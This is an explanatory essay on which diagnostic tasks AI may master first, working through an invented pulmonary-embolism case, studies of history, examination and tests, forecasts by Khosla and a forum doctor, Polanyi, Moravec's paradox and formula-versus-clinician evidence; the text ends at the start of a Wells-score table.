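# Which diagnostic tasks AI masters first: measured data, medical records and the bedside

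## How a diagnosis is made, and the three kinds of task in it

Medical diagnosis means finding out which condition, if any, explains a person's symptoms. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by an expert committee of the American National Academies, describes it as a cycle. A clinician gathers information, interprets it, settles on a working diagnosis and then gathers more, until the explanation is good enough to base treatment on, even if it isn't certain. Some of the information comes from the history, which is the patient's own account of the illness, given in answer to the doctor's questions. The rest comes from physical examination, tests and the opinions of colleagues.

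Computer programs can now do parts of this work. According to a long-standing forecast, they will surpass clinicians first at judging measured data, then at interpreting the patient's record, and last at dealing with the patient in person. Real cases mix these three kinds of work, so testing the forecast requires a way to tell which kind each step involves.

### One patient, from first complaint to treatment

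Mrs Dale, an invented patient, is 62 and had knee surgery three weeks ago. She also has mild heart failure, which means her heart pumps less well than it should. One morning she suddenly becomes short of breath, with a sharp pain whenever she breathes in, and her daughter drives her to an emergency department. One possible cause is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung. Breathlessness and pain on breathing are its most common symptoms, but many other conditions cause both. Fewer than one in ten people whom doctors evaluate for a pulmonary embolism have one, according to the American guideline (Creager, 2026).

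A nurse at the entrance asks what has happened and clips a sensor to Mrs Dale's finger. Her pulse is 104 and her oxygen level is slightly low. The nurse types one line for the doctor: "short of breath, heart failure".

Before going to the cubicle, the doctor reads what other people have written about Mrs Dale. A cardiologist's letter describes her heart failure. The surgeon's discharge letter mentions the operation and a month's course of blood-thinning tablets, which ought to make a clot less likely. The doctor then talks to Mrs Dale, who says she stopped the tablets after five days because they upset her stomach, which nobody had written down. This removes a reason to doubt a clot. It also affects which tests the doctor can trust, because most of the studies behind the usual blood test left out people on blood thinners. The National Academies committee considers checking the record with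 the patient an ordinary part of taking a history.

Next the doctor looks at the veins in the neck, listens to the heart and lungs, and compares the two calves for swelling. She finds nothing definite. She thinks an embolism is possible but no more likely than a flare-up of the heart failure, and orders a D-dimer test, which measures a protein fragment that the body releases as clots break down. For patients with a probability of embolism below 50%, the guideline cut-off is ten times the patient's age, in micrograms per litre. Mrs Dale's cut-off is therefore 620. Her result is 1,450, so she has a CT scan with dye in the lung arteries, which is the standard imaging test. On the scan, a radiologist sees a gap where a clot blocks the dye. Under the guideline, a positive scan is enough to make the diagnosis. Finally the doctor goes back to the cubicle to explain the result and to find out which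 blood thinner Mrs Dale will keep taking.

Comparing the D-dimer with its cut-off and finding the gap on the scan are *objective-data tasks*, which means reaching a conclusion from measurements, images or traces by set or learned criteria. Someone can state the criteria, as with the D-dimer rule, or a person or program can learn them from labelled examples, as radiologists learn many of theirs by seeing many scans. Reading the two letters is a *record task*, which means reaching a conclusion from what others have written and stored about the patient, such as notes, results and letters. The conversation about the tablets, the examination and the choice of drug are *bedside tasks*, in which the clinician obtains or judges information in direct contact with the patient, by talking, looking, listening and touching, and agrees with the patient what to do.

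### Hard cases at the borders

Each label applies to a step in a diagnosis, so the same fact about a patient can appear in all three kinds of task. A heart murmur, the whooshing sound of turbulent blood flow, is one example. A doctor who listens for one through a stethoscope is doing a bedside task: she chooses where to place the instrument, asks the patient to lean forward or hold a breath, and judges a sound that is gone a moment later. Classifying a recording from an electronic stethoscope is an objective-data task, and reading "known murmur" in the notes is a record task. The distinction matters in practice because doctors are bad at detecting murmurs by ear. *FAMULATUR PLUS*, a paper on teaching physical examination, cites a test in which only 37% of physicians detected a mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, by listening.

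A pain score is a patient's own report expressed as a number. When Mrs Dale rates her pain at seven out of ten, no instrument produces the seven, and nobody can check it against anything outside her report. Asking for the score is a bedside task, and so is noticing whether she winces as she answers. Once the nurse has typed the score into the chart, using it is a record task. A formula that takes the score as an input still depends on someone having asked her, even though its criteria are fully explicit.

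Scan reports cause the most confusion in discussions of AI, because people use "interpreting the CT" to mean both reading the scan and reading the report. A program given the images performs an objective-data task, while one given the radiologist's report performs a record task and lacks whatever the radiologist overlooked or left out.

Some tools deliberately combine facts about the patient with the clinician's judgement. The Wells score, a points system for estimating the risk of an embolism, includes items such as a fast pulse and recent surgery, which give Mrs Dale 1.5 points each. It also awards three points if the clinician thinks an embolism more likely than any other diagnosis. That opinion would be the largest single contribution to her score, raising it from three to six and moving her from the "unlikely" group to the "likely" one. Medicine is also deliberately replacing some judgements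 with measurements. Once a scan has confirmed an embolism, the Creager committee wants radiologists to report the measured ratio between the widths of the heart's two main chambers, in preference to a subjective description of how strained the heart looks.

### From a list of possibilities to a probability

Before any test comes back, Mrs Dale's doctor is considering worsening heart failure, embolism, pneumonia and perhaps a strained chest muscle. This ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings is called the differential diagnosis. Researchers often score such lists by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k entries.

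The reference standard is the finding or judgement used to decide whether a diagnosis is correct. For an embolism, it may be the CT scan or whether a clot is found within three months. For many other conditions, it is a panel's opinion or the discharge diagnosis in the notes. A high score against such an opinion or recorded diagnosis partly measures agreement with the people who made it.

Two figures describe how well a test separates ill people from healthy ones. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Neither tells Mrs Dale what she wants to know, which is how likely she is to have a clot given her result. For that the doctor also needs the pre-test probability, the chance of disease before the result arrives. She may take it from a points score or from clinical gestalt, her overall impression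 formed without a stated rule; the guideline accepts either. Bayes' rule then combines the three numbers into a post-test probability. For a negative result, with p as the pre-test probability:

post-test probability = p × (1 − sensitivity) / [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity]

Suppose, for illustration, that the pre-test probability is 20%, the sensitivity 95% and the specificity 40%. Among 1,000 women like Mrs Dale, 200 have a clot, and the test misses 10 of them. Of the 800 without a clot, 320 test negative. In total, 330 women test negative and 10 of them have a clot, so the post-test probability after a negative result is about 3%.

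A positive result is much less informative. Of the 670 women who test positive, 190 have a clot and 480 don't, so the probability of a clot is 28%. That is too low for a diagnosis, which is why Mrs Dale had a scan after her raised D-dimer.

The probability of an embolism after a test depends heavily on the probability before it. After the same negative test, a woman who began at 50% ends at 11%, and one who began at 10% ends at 1.4%. Specialists accept a 2% failure rate for ruling out an embolism, so on these invented figures a negative test would be good enough only for the woman who began at 10%. Actual D-dimer strategies do better than the example. In a study of 3,346 patients that the guideline cites, clots were found within three months in 0.3% of those over 50 whose doctors had relied on the more lenient, age-adjusted cut-off. Even so, while an analyser can measure the blood sample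 without any information about Mrs Dale, nobody can interpret the result for her without a pre-test probability, which comes largely from the history, the examination and the notes. The same is true of symptoms and signs, which also have a sensitivity and a specificity, though few clinicians ever work them out.

### How much the history, the examination and the tests contribute

If one source of information settled most diagnoses, the tasks that supply it would matter most. Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975) studied this at a British hospital clinic in *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation*. Physicians recorded a diagnosis for each new patient after reading the family doctor's letter and taking a history, and again after the examination. The researchers compared these with the diagnosis in the case notes two months later. In 66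 of 80 patients (about 82%), the physician had the final diagnosis after the letter and the history. The examination was useful in seven more, and laboratory tests in another seven.

Benseñor (2003), in *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?*, describes later studies with similar results. In 1979, Sandler analysed 630 patients and found the history decisive in 56% of diagnoses. In 1992, Peterson and colleagues studied 80 American outpatients and attributed 76% of diagnoses to the history, 12% to the examination and 11% to tests. The physicians' self-rated confidence in the correct diagnosis rose from 7.1 out of ten after the history to 8.2 after the examination and 9.3 after the tests. An Indian repeat study, *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000), attributed the diagnosis to the history in 77 of the 98 patients who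 ended up with one.

Benseñor concludes that contact with the patient is still the most powerful tool doctors have. The British figures support a weaker claim. The physicians in that clinic read the family doctor's letter first, and in 37 of the 80 patients the diagnosis in the letter never changed (four of these were patients whom nobody managed to diagnose). A good part of what later writers credit to the history was therefore on paper before the physician asked any questions, although the family doctor had presumably talked to the patient before writing the letter. Hampton and colleagues also left out 40 patients referred for high blood pressure, because a physical sign had already supplied the diagnosis. If those 40 are included and credited to the examination, the history's share falls to 55%.

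The shares also vary with the kind of patient. Hampton and colleagues, who studied outpatients in 1975, warned against extrapolating from non-urgent referrals and said that physical signs may be of paramount importance in emergencies. Their shares may therefore not hold for Mrs Dale, who has chest symptoms in an emergency department. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* summarises a study by Leuppi and colleagues of 243 patients with chest symptoms, in which doctors had the right diagnosis after the history in only 41%. Paley, Zornitzki and Cohen (2011), in *Utility of clinical examination in the diagnosis of emergency department patients*, studied people admitted to hospital from an emergency department. According to a news report on the study in HealthExec's *AIM*, the history alone was the key to diagnosis in about 20% of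 the 442 patients, while it needed the examination in another 40% and basic tests in 33%. Injuries are even harder to find from history and examination. *Prediction of blunt traumatic injuries and hospital admission* reports that experienced surgeons relying on these alone would have missed 43 of 92.

The shares also don't separate the information in a history from the skill of getting it. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*, an early test of the chatbot ChatGPT, used 30 vignettes, which are written cases, usually edited to hold the relevant facts and little else. ChatGPT gave the correct diagnosis in 76.6% of them from the history alone, almost the same as Peterson's figure, and in 93.3% from the full text. But ChatGPT didn't interview anyone. Someone had already asked the questions, kept the useful answers and typed them up, which turned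 a bedside task into a record task.

A deeper difficulty with dividing up the credit is that early steps influence later ones. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. In about 4% of the visits, the triage nurse's typed line mentioned heart failure, as Mrs Dale's did. After adjustment for differences between the patients, physicians tested for a clot in 8.8% of those visits and 13.4% of the rest, and when they did test, they took 15 minutes longer to do so. Yet the share of patients diagnosed with a clot within 30 days was practically the same, at 1.2% against 1.1%. The most likely explanation is that the mention of heart failure drew physicians' attention away from clots. Ly and colleagues could not rule out that the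 patients had presented their trouble as heart failure to both the nurse and the physician.

*The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* reports that doctors often have the right idea very early, from very little information, and that the examination and urgent tests then mostly eliminate alternatives. Counting only the step that first produced the right diagnosis therefore leaves out the contribution of a scan that ruled out the other candidates.

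Tests have also changed since 1975, when physicians ordered chest X-rays, blood counts and barium meals. They had no CT scan of the lung arteries to settle a case like Mrs Dale's, so tests' small contribution then is a poor guide to what they can contribute now.

### What it would mean for a machine to master a task

Most current research on machine diagnosis uses one of two kinds of program. An image classifier takes a picture, such as a scan or a photograph of the skin, and gives a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "clot" and "no clot". Its developers supply many images that experts have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A large language model (LLM) learns from vast amounts of text, at first by predicting which word or fragment comes next. It reads and writes language, and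 can often take in images too. It has no fixed list of answers, so it can produce a differential diagnosis for an unusual case or ask a patient questions.

People who call a program "better than doctors" usually mean that it beats clinicians when researchers give both the same scans or vignettes and score their answers against a reference standard. This is the easiest claim to test and the fairest comparison of skill at the chosen task, but it leaves out whatever happened before the scans or vignettes existed. For example, a vignette of Mrs Dale's case would already mention the abandoned tablets.

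Working safely in a clinic without clinicians is a harder standard, because average accuracy can hide a few dangerous errors. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives an example from early 2026. ChatGPT Health, a health version of the chatbot, never recommended too little urgency in 128 responses about four textbook emergencies, among them stroke and meningitis. It recommended too little urgency in 33 responses about two less clear-cut emergencies, and 28 of those concerned a worsening asthma attack. Its explanations listed the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing but then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A clinician on duty might catch such an error. A program that works alone has to make such errors very rarely, and the 2% limit for embolism gives some idea of how rarely.

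The most demanding meaning is that patients end up healthier, which accuracy does not guarantee. The National Academies committee pointed out that most of the evidence on any diagnostic test concerns its accuracy, not its effect on patients. Some of the studies it reviewed found that 20 to 50% of advanced imaging results gave no information that improved the outcome, though those studies ignored the value of a negative scan in deciding what to do next. Even for the delayed clot tests in the veterans' hospitals, there was no evidence on whether the delay had harmed anyone. To show a benefit to health, researchers have to follow patients whose doctors used the program and similar patients whose doctors did not, and compare their deaths, complications or days in hospital.

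## The argument that measured data comes first and the bedside last

### Two versions of the forecast

A practising doctor made an early version of this forecast on the web forum LessWrong, in the comments on a post dated 29 October 2014 (GreaterWrong, 2014, a mirror of the forum). Someone had suggested that hospital software should show staff an updated list of the most likely diagnoses. The doctor answered that most cases are too easy and common to justify filling in forms for a program, and that a diagnostician's mental picture is usually much more complete than the notes. The doctor also said machines would be unable to take a history, judge its reliability or observe a patient with the senses for quite some time, but thought a machine working alone could make up for many of its faults by interpreting records and test results more accurately.

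If that is right, a machine could diagnose better than doctors overall while still being worse at the bedside, provided its lead on records and results was large enough. So we can't predict when machines will beat doctors at diagnosis as a whole just from the order in which they master the tasks.

Another commenter doubted that bedside diagnosis would remain beyond AI for long. The commenter thought a program that could hold a basic conversation could take a history and compare it with public records, though it would probably be worse at judging whether the patient's story was consistent. Because a webcam can measure a pulse, the commenter guessed that a machine would detect lies about as well as the average doctor. The doctor had said that knowing hundreds of patients personally was an immense help. The commenter replied that if the whole British health service used one machine, every patient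 would always see a "doctor" who had known them for years.

The doctor said that body language matters little in spotting lies, because lies make either no medical sense or too much. This helps the case for AI more than the doctor's own, since a program can read the content of a story from a transcript. Honest errors seem a harder problem than lies, because patients and the relatives who speak for them misremember, and home carers pass on their own guesses at the diagnosis.

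*Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?*, a January 2012 essay by Vinod Khosla, had already divided the work between machines and people differently. It forecast that within 10 to 15 years, or by the start of 2027 at the latest, a phone assistant would give a far more accurate opinion than the average physician. Khosla, a venture capitalist who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, recalled in Xconomy's *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)* that he first looked at health care as a possible charitable project in India. He concluded that even an unlimited budget could not produce enough doctors there within ten years.

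Khosla handed machines much of what the doctor on LessWrong reserved for people. Patients already describe their own symptoms, he argued, and the techniques behind language translation could turn "I feel itchy" into medical vocabulary. Phones could take the pulse and photograph a rash. People would keep bedside manner, empathy, advice and caring, and the best 10 or 20% of doctors would help to improve the software for at least two more decades. His line therefore runs through the middle of the bedside task: machines collect the information and people give the comfort. (Some writers now dispute even that, and think machines may suit the human side better.)

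Khosla's best-known prediction changed as he repeated it. In *Vinod Khosla*, Liu, a family doctor, reports that Khosla said in a 2012 conference speech that machines could replace 80% of doctors, and that a driverless car was "two orders of magnitude more complex" than a correct diagnosis. By December of that year, in *Technology Will Replace 80-Percent of What Doctors Do*, Khosla was instead predicting the replacement of 80% of what doctors do, with "Dr. Algorithm" making the diagnosis and "the most humane humans" giving the care. The two claims are different, since a profession can hand over most of its tasks and keep all its members. In 2016 a rival investor said that Khosla expected doctors to go away. Khosla objected angrily, as Fortune's *How virtual doctor visits could rehumanize health care* (2016) reports, and republished a long paper about freeing 80% of doctors' time for the human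 aspects of their work.

Khosla had invested in some of the devices he praised, and he offered little evidence. He did cite a trial in which medical assistants using a diagnostic program from a company called Lifecom were 91% accurate without laboratory tests, imaging or examinations. He didn't say who the patients were or what the reference standard was. If the figure is sound, it doesn't fit the predicted order well, because the program did well without measured data.

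### The argument in four premises

Neither the doctor nor Khosla set the argument out formally. It can be reconstructed like this:

1. A task whose inputs are already digital needs no body and no new sensor.
2. If a task has answers that someone can check, developers can train and test a program on it at scale.
3. People combine many weak cues inconsistently, and a program does not.
4. Clinicians learn things from patients that nobody ever writes down.

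Comparing a blood result with a cut-off, or finding a clot on a scan, involves digital inputs and answers that are easy to check, and depends little on unwritten information. Record tasks also have digital inputs, and a thick file contains many weak cues for a program to combine, but the answers are harder to check and the file lacks anything nobody typed. At the bedside, a program needs a microphone, a camera or a hand to gather its inputs. Few consultations are labelled with the best next question, and the clinician can observe information that nobody has written down. AI should therefore master measured data first, the record second and the bedside last.

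The third premise does little to explain the order in which AI masters the tasks, because people presumably weigh cues inconsistently in all three kinds. It explains why machines should overtake clinicians and not just match them.

Somebody has to produce the digital inputs that a diagnostic program reads. Mrs Dale had a scan only because a doctor suspected a clot and ordered a D-dimer. If the nurse's typed line had kept the doctor's mind on heart failure, even a program that read lung scans perfectly would not have helped her. The second commenter on LessWrong gave a similar reason why hospitals had made so little use of diagnostic formulas, even though these had matched experts for about 50 years. A formula typically needed about four measurements, and by the time a doctor had taken them, the doctor also had a diagnosis. Typing in the numbers for a few extra percentage points of accuracy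 seldom seemed worth the trouble.

Khosla's solution was to let patients record the data themselves. He described an iPhone case that records a heart trace for less than a dollar per use, a phone attachment that photographs the ear and the skin, and a planned chip to identify gases in the breath. Each device turns part of a bedside task into an objective-data task, just as an electronic stethoscope does for a murmur. The first premise therefore depends partly on what equipment is available at the time. It protects the bedside examination from AI less than it seems to, at least for looking and listening. It protects touch better, because nothing on Khosla's list could press on a painful abdomen.

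**Checkable answers.** A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once, with certainty, who won each one. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, suggests in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that the lack of such a check may be what limits machines in fields like law, where a program can write a million arguments but nobody can quickly tell it which are good. Medicine falls somewhere in between. A clot found within three months is a fact about the patient, but many labels on scans and records are clinicians' opinions.

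A program trained on opinions learns the mistakes in them. Suppose developers asked physicians to label recordings of heart sounds, and most missed a narrowed mitral valve, as they do by stethoscope. The program would learn to call most narrowed valves normal, and would score well against those labels. Labels taken from ultrasound scans of the same hearts would avoid this. Errors that most physicians share matter more than random ones, which tend to cancel out over many labels. So the second premise favours tasks with an independent reference standard, and many objective-data tasks don't have one.

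In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *More Phones, Fewer Doctors*, Khosla described an experiment in which researchers gave the same data to 40 cardiologists and asked whether the patient should have heart surgery. Half said yes. When the researchers asked the same cardiologists again two years later, 40% had changed their minds. Khosla doesn't name the study, and a case that splits experts evenly may be a close call. But if the question has a right answer, a cardiologist who gave both answers on the same data was wrong once. Labels from these cardiologists would also have been close to useless for training an AI.

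The usual reply is that people notice exceptions. One participant on LessWrong mentioned a professional athlete whose resting pulse is far below normal, and a nurse who records hiccups as coughs. A doctor could spot either at once, while a program would treat the pulse as abnormal and the hiccups as coughs. A second commenter agreed that exceptions exist but doubted that doctors can tell them from ordinary cases.

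Some arithmetic shows what depends on this. When a formula and a clinician disagree about a yes-or-no diagnosis, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree about a share *d* of patients, and the formula is right in a share *q* of those disagreements, then

formula's accuracy − clinician's accuracy = d × (2q − 1)

Suppose a clinician and a formula disagree about 100 patients in 1,000, and the formula is right about 60 of them. The formula is then right about 20 more patients than the clinician. If she could override it only for the other 40, she would do better than either her own judgment or the formula alone. If she overrides it every time she disagrees, she will be wrong about 20 more patients than the formula would have been. Noticing exceptions therefore helps only if she is right more than half the time when she acts on them.

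The reply was also stronger in 2014 than it is now. A formula with four inputs can't use the fact that a patient is a professional athlete, but an LLM can if someone has written it down. The exceptions an LLM still can't account for are therefore mostly those missing from the record.

Nobody had written down that Mrs Dale had stopped taking her tablets until the doctor asked about them. In principle, a recording of the conversation could easily fill that gap, because it would contain her answer and any hesitation before it. Khosla expected software to interview patients and take their demeanour into account. He also described a company that, with the user's permission, collects thousands of data points a day from a phone, enough to reveal that someone has stopped walking from the bedroom to the kitchen to eat. Doctors don't learn that in a consultation, so in some respects the machine has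 an advantage in gathering unwritten information.

Liu objected that some of what doctors have, such as experience, intuition, therapeutic touch and listening, may never be codified. This is a stronger claim than the fourth premise, because Liu means knowledge that doctors could not put into words even if they tried. Mrs Dale's tablets went unrecorded because nobody had asked about them.

### Polanyi on knowledge that nobody can state

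The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His first example was that people can recognise an acquaintance's face among thousands, yet usually can't say how they do it. Polanyi thought people could still communicate some of this knowledge. He pointed out that the police had begun to show witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, so that a witness could assemble a suspect's face by picking out features he couldn't describe.

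The medical example in Polanyi's earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is awkward for anyone who cites him to argue that AI will master the bedside last, because it is about reading chest X-rays. He describes a student who is learning to read them. At first the student sees only the shadows of the heart and ribs with a few blotches between them, and the experts seem to be making things up. After some weeks of listening to the radiologist and looking at many X-rays, the student gradually stops noticing the ribs and begins to see the lungs.

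That is an objective-data task that depends heavily on tacit knowledge, and it is close to how developers train an image classifier. Polanyi's argument was a serious obstacle for programs whose authors had to write every rule by hand, but it is a much smaller one for programs that learn from examples, provided the examples exist. Hospitals store millions of X-rays along with somebody's verdict on them. When a doctor glances at a patient and decides that she looks ill, hospitals don't normally keep either the view or the verdict. The fourth premise therefore survives as a point about what hospitals record, but it gives no reason to think that machines can't learn a skill just because the people who have it can't explain it.

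### Moravec's paradox and a different order

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, also distrusted stated rules. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), he said that the founders of artificial intelligence had made a giant mistake in hoping to build full intelligence from the conscious surface of thought, because most intuition is unconscious. But he drew a different conclusion about which tasks would be hard for machines.

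*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes a result that surprised researchers in the early 1970s. Their programs could already reason about as well as first-year college students, but when they attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Twenty years later, computers played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable. Moravec concluded that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting, and he explained the difference by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain do it superbly, whereas rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people aren't very good at it. The observation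 that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa, is now known as Moravec's paradox.

Applied to Mrs Dale, the evolutionary argument divides the work differently from the three kinds of task. Talking with her about her tablets uses language, which is a recent skill in evolutionary terms, so AI should master it early. Examining her neck veins and calves requires sight, touch and movement, which AI should master late. Finding a clot on a scan is a kind of seeing, so by this reasoning it should be harder for a machine than reading the surgeon's letter.

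| Step in Mrs Dale's diagnosis | Place in the order by kind of task | Place in the order by perception and movement |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the D-dimer with its cut-off | First | First |
| Finding the clot on the scan | First | Late |
| Reading the two letters | Second | Early |
| Asking about the tablets | Last | Early |
| Examining the veins and calves | Last | Last |

Moravec's explanation implies "talk early, touch late", but he did not predict it himself. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) compares human abilities to a landscape that computers are slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, and chess is in the foothills. The peaks, which he expected to stay dry for up to another half-century, are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and "social interaction". Taking a history involves social interaction as well as words.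 Asking Mrs Dale whether she finished her tablets is mostly language, but noticing that she is embarrassed about the answer draws on an ability much older than speech. An LLM learns from text, which records words far better than embarrassment, so the prediction is most likely to hold for written conversations.

Narayanan doubts that the paradox predicts anything. He says nobody has ever tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and that it seems true because AI researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and tasks that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to fit the paradox. He also points out that researchers used to cite computer vision as a standard example of a hard problem, until machines improved dramatically at recognising objects around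 2012. Khosla's comparison with the driverless car has also become less convincing, since Narayanan now describes self-driving cars as much safer than human drivers.

The history of vision is a reason not to apply Moravec's order to scans in particular. Narayanan's point about selection also applies to the medical forecast. Developers build programs where labelled data already exist, so scans might come first because hospitals had archives of them, not because reading them is easier than talking to patients. The predicted order could then still be right, but it would be a poor guide to what happens once someone starts collecting recordings of consultations.

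### Observations that would decide between the two orders

Both orders put the physical examination last, so a continuing human lead in feeling abdomens and comparing calves supports both equally. Choosing between the orders requires comparing when a machine first did better with scans, records and conversation than clinicians who had the same information.

The order by kind of task predicts that machines overtook clinicians first on scans and heart traces, then on complete records, and are still behind when they have to get the information from the patient themselves. A program that interviewed real patients better than doctors do, while radiologists were still ahead on scans, would refute this order and support Moravec's. Evidence against Moravec's order would be machines surpassing clinicians at reading images well before they could reason about a written case, or taking as long to master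 conversation as touch. Vignettes can't settle whether machines can match doctors in conversation, because the interviewing has already been done.

If clinicians do keep a lead at the bedside, researchers can look for its source by having the doctor use the same text chat as the program. If the lead disappears, it came from the doctor's senses and presence, and if it remains, it comes from skill at asking questions and interpreting the answers. Telling some patients that they are talking to a person and others that they are talking to a machine, regardless of which is true, would show how much patients hold back because they believe they are talking to a machine.

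The fourth premise allows a more direct test. Researchers could give a program the doctor's note of a consultation, then a full recording of the same consultation, and compare its diagnoses. A large improvement would mean that the note had left out useful information that a microphone can capture. If the recording made no difference and the doctor still diagnosed more accurately, her advantage would have to come from something else, perhaps what she felt when examining the patient or having met the patient before.

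## Combining measured findings by formula

Researchers have been testing one premise of the forecast since the 1920s, that people combine weak cues inconsistently and a program does not. Most used formulas that assigned a number to each finding on a short list and added the numbers up, which is far simpler than any current AI system. People still gathered the findings, and the formula replaced only the last step, in which a clinician weighs them and decides.

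### Why a fixed rule does well

Suppose 100 patients have identical findings and 70 of them have appendicitis. A formula that diagnoses appendicitis in all 100 is right 70 times. A surgeon who knows the proportion, but follows hunches unrelated to the disease, might diagnose appendicitis in 70 patients and something else in 30. On average, she will be correct on 49 of the 70 and 9 of the 30, or 58 in total. That is 12 fewer than the formula, only because she treated identical cases differently. Tiredness or the memory of a case she missed last week can make her inconsistent in this way, whereas a formula gives a fever the same weight every time.

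A formula can also correctly use base rates, meaning how common each disease is before anyone looks at the findings. Of the patients admitted to one Leeds surgical unit with sudden abdominal pain in 1971, 28% had appendicitis and 49% had pain for which nobody found a cause. If a sign occurred in 75% of people with appendicitis and 20% of people with unexplained pain, then among 1,000 such patients, 210 with appendicitis and 98 with unexplained pain would have it. Leaving other diseases aside, a patient with the sign would have a 68% chance of appendicitis. A doctor who compared only the 75% and the 20% would put the chance at 79% and would operate too often.

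Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives a general version of the argument. Group the patients by their data, x, and give everyone in a group the same prediction, p. Then

average score = sum over all x of (n_x / N) × [q_x × S(p, 1) + (1 − q_x) × S(p, 0)]

Here N is the number of patients, n_x is the number in the group and q_x is the share of the group who have the disease. S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) are the scores for predicting p when a patient has the disease and when the patient doesn't. Whatever the scoring rule, the best prediction for a group depends only on q_x, and the obvious way to estimate q_x is to count past patients. Recht calls this a rigged game because choosing to judge by averages already determines which method wins.

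The argument holds only if the list of possible answers is short, a machine can read the data, and future patients resemble past ones. It also concerns the best possible rule, and the rule a hospital uses may be far from the best.

### Meehl's comparison and the studies that followed

The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early evidence in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared expert judgment with formulas as ways of combining any kind of information, so a formula could include an interviewer's impression if someone had recorded it as a number. In all of the roughly 20 studies available at the time, the formula did at least as well as the experts, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). Meehl had originally counted one study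 in the clinicians' favor, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.

In one of the medical studies, by Wittman in 1941, psychiatrists predicted how each patient with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, and Wittman made separate predictions from a 30-item scale. The scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%. Many of the items were vague judgements by psychiatrists, and Wittman had set the weights by hand from earlier research. The psychiatrists' impressions therefore predicted the outcome much better when a formula combined them than when the psychiatrists did.

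Grove, Zald and colleagues updated the evidence in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis that pooled 617 comparisons between human and mechanical predictions about health or behaviour, drawn from 136 studies. They counted a study as favouring one side if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% accuracy. By this measure, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the clinicians. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

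Clinicians with more training or experience did no better against the formulas, and extra information did not make up the difference. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and the formula never had more than the clinicians. The eight studies that favored the clinicians had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and the clinicians' additional information.

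The exact weights seem to matter less than applying them every time. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, published 25 years after Meehl's book, presents evidence that even formulas with equal weights beat clinical intuition at predicting a number from other numbers. But Grove and colleagues got their best results from formulas with fitted weights, so fitting also helps.

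### Abdominal pain in Leeds

Many of the pooled studies were not about medicine, and some predicted parole violations or bankruptcies. A trial at the General Infirmary in Leeds is closer to ordinary diagnosis. During 1971, Tim de Dombal and colleagues studied 304 emergency patients with abdominal pain. Hasman notes in a later commentary that they chose this complaint deliberately. Seven diagnoses covered more than 97% of the patients, and surgeons usually confirmed the diagnosis by operating, which gave a better reference standard than another doctor's opinion.

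A registrar, a doctor in specialist training, questioned and examined each patient. The researchers entered the registrar's findings into a program that used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each disease, and they kept the results from the surgical team.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeons, the most junior doctors (266 patients) | 72.2% |
| Registrars | 77.0% |
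| Most senior clinician to see the patient | 79.6% |
| Program | 91.8% |

The fairest comparison is with the registrars, because the program used their findings. The senior clinicians had an advantage, since they often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer.

The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and the senior clinicians identified 75. The program mistook unexplained pain for appendicitis 6 times, and the clinicians did so 27 times. Deliberate caution doesn't explain the clinicians' results, because they had more false alarms and also missed more cases. Surgeons have good reason to lean towards appendicitis, since missing it is more dangerous than operating unnecessarily, but doing so would have led to more false alarms and fewer misses.

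Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tested such a system in eight centres with over 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The doctors' initial diagnoses were right in about 46% of cases before they had the program and 65% while they were using it. Some of that improvement may have come from having to fill in a form carefully for every patient, since the doctors started using the form and the program at the same time.

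In both studies, doctors still had to press on the abdomen and ask where it hurt. The Leeds trial is strong evidence that a machine could combine bedside findings better than surgeons in 1971, but it did not test whether a machine could obtain them.

### A bedside judgement inside the Wells score

The Wells score for lung clots looks like a purely objective formula until one asks where each answer comes from. A total above 4 makes a clot "likely", and 4 or below makes it "unlikely". This is Mrs Dale's full score:

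| Item | Points available | Mrs Dale | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
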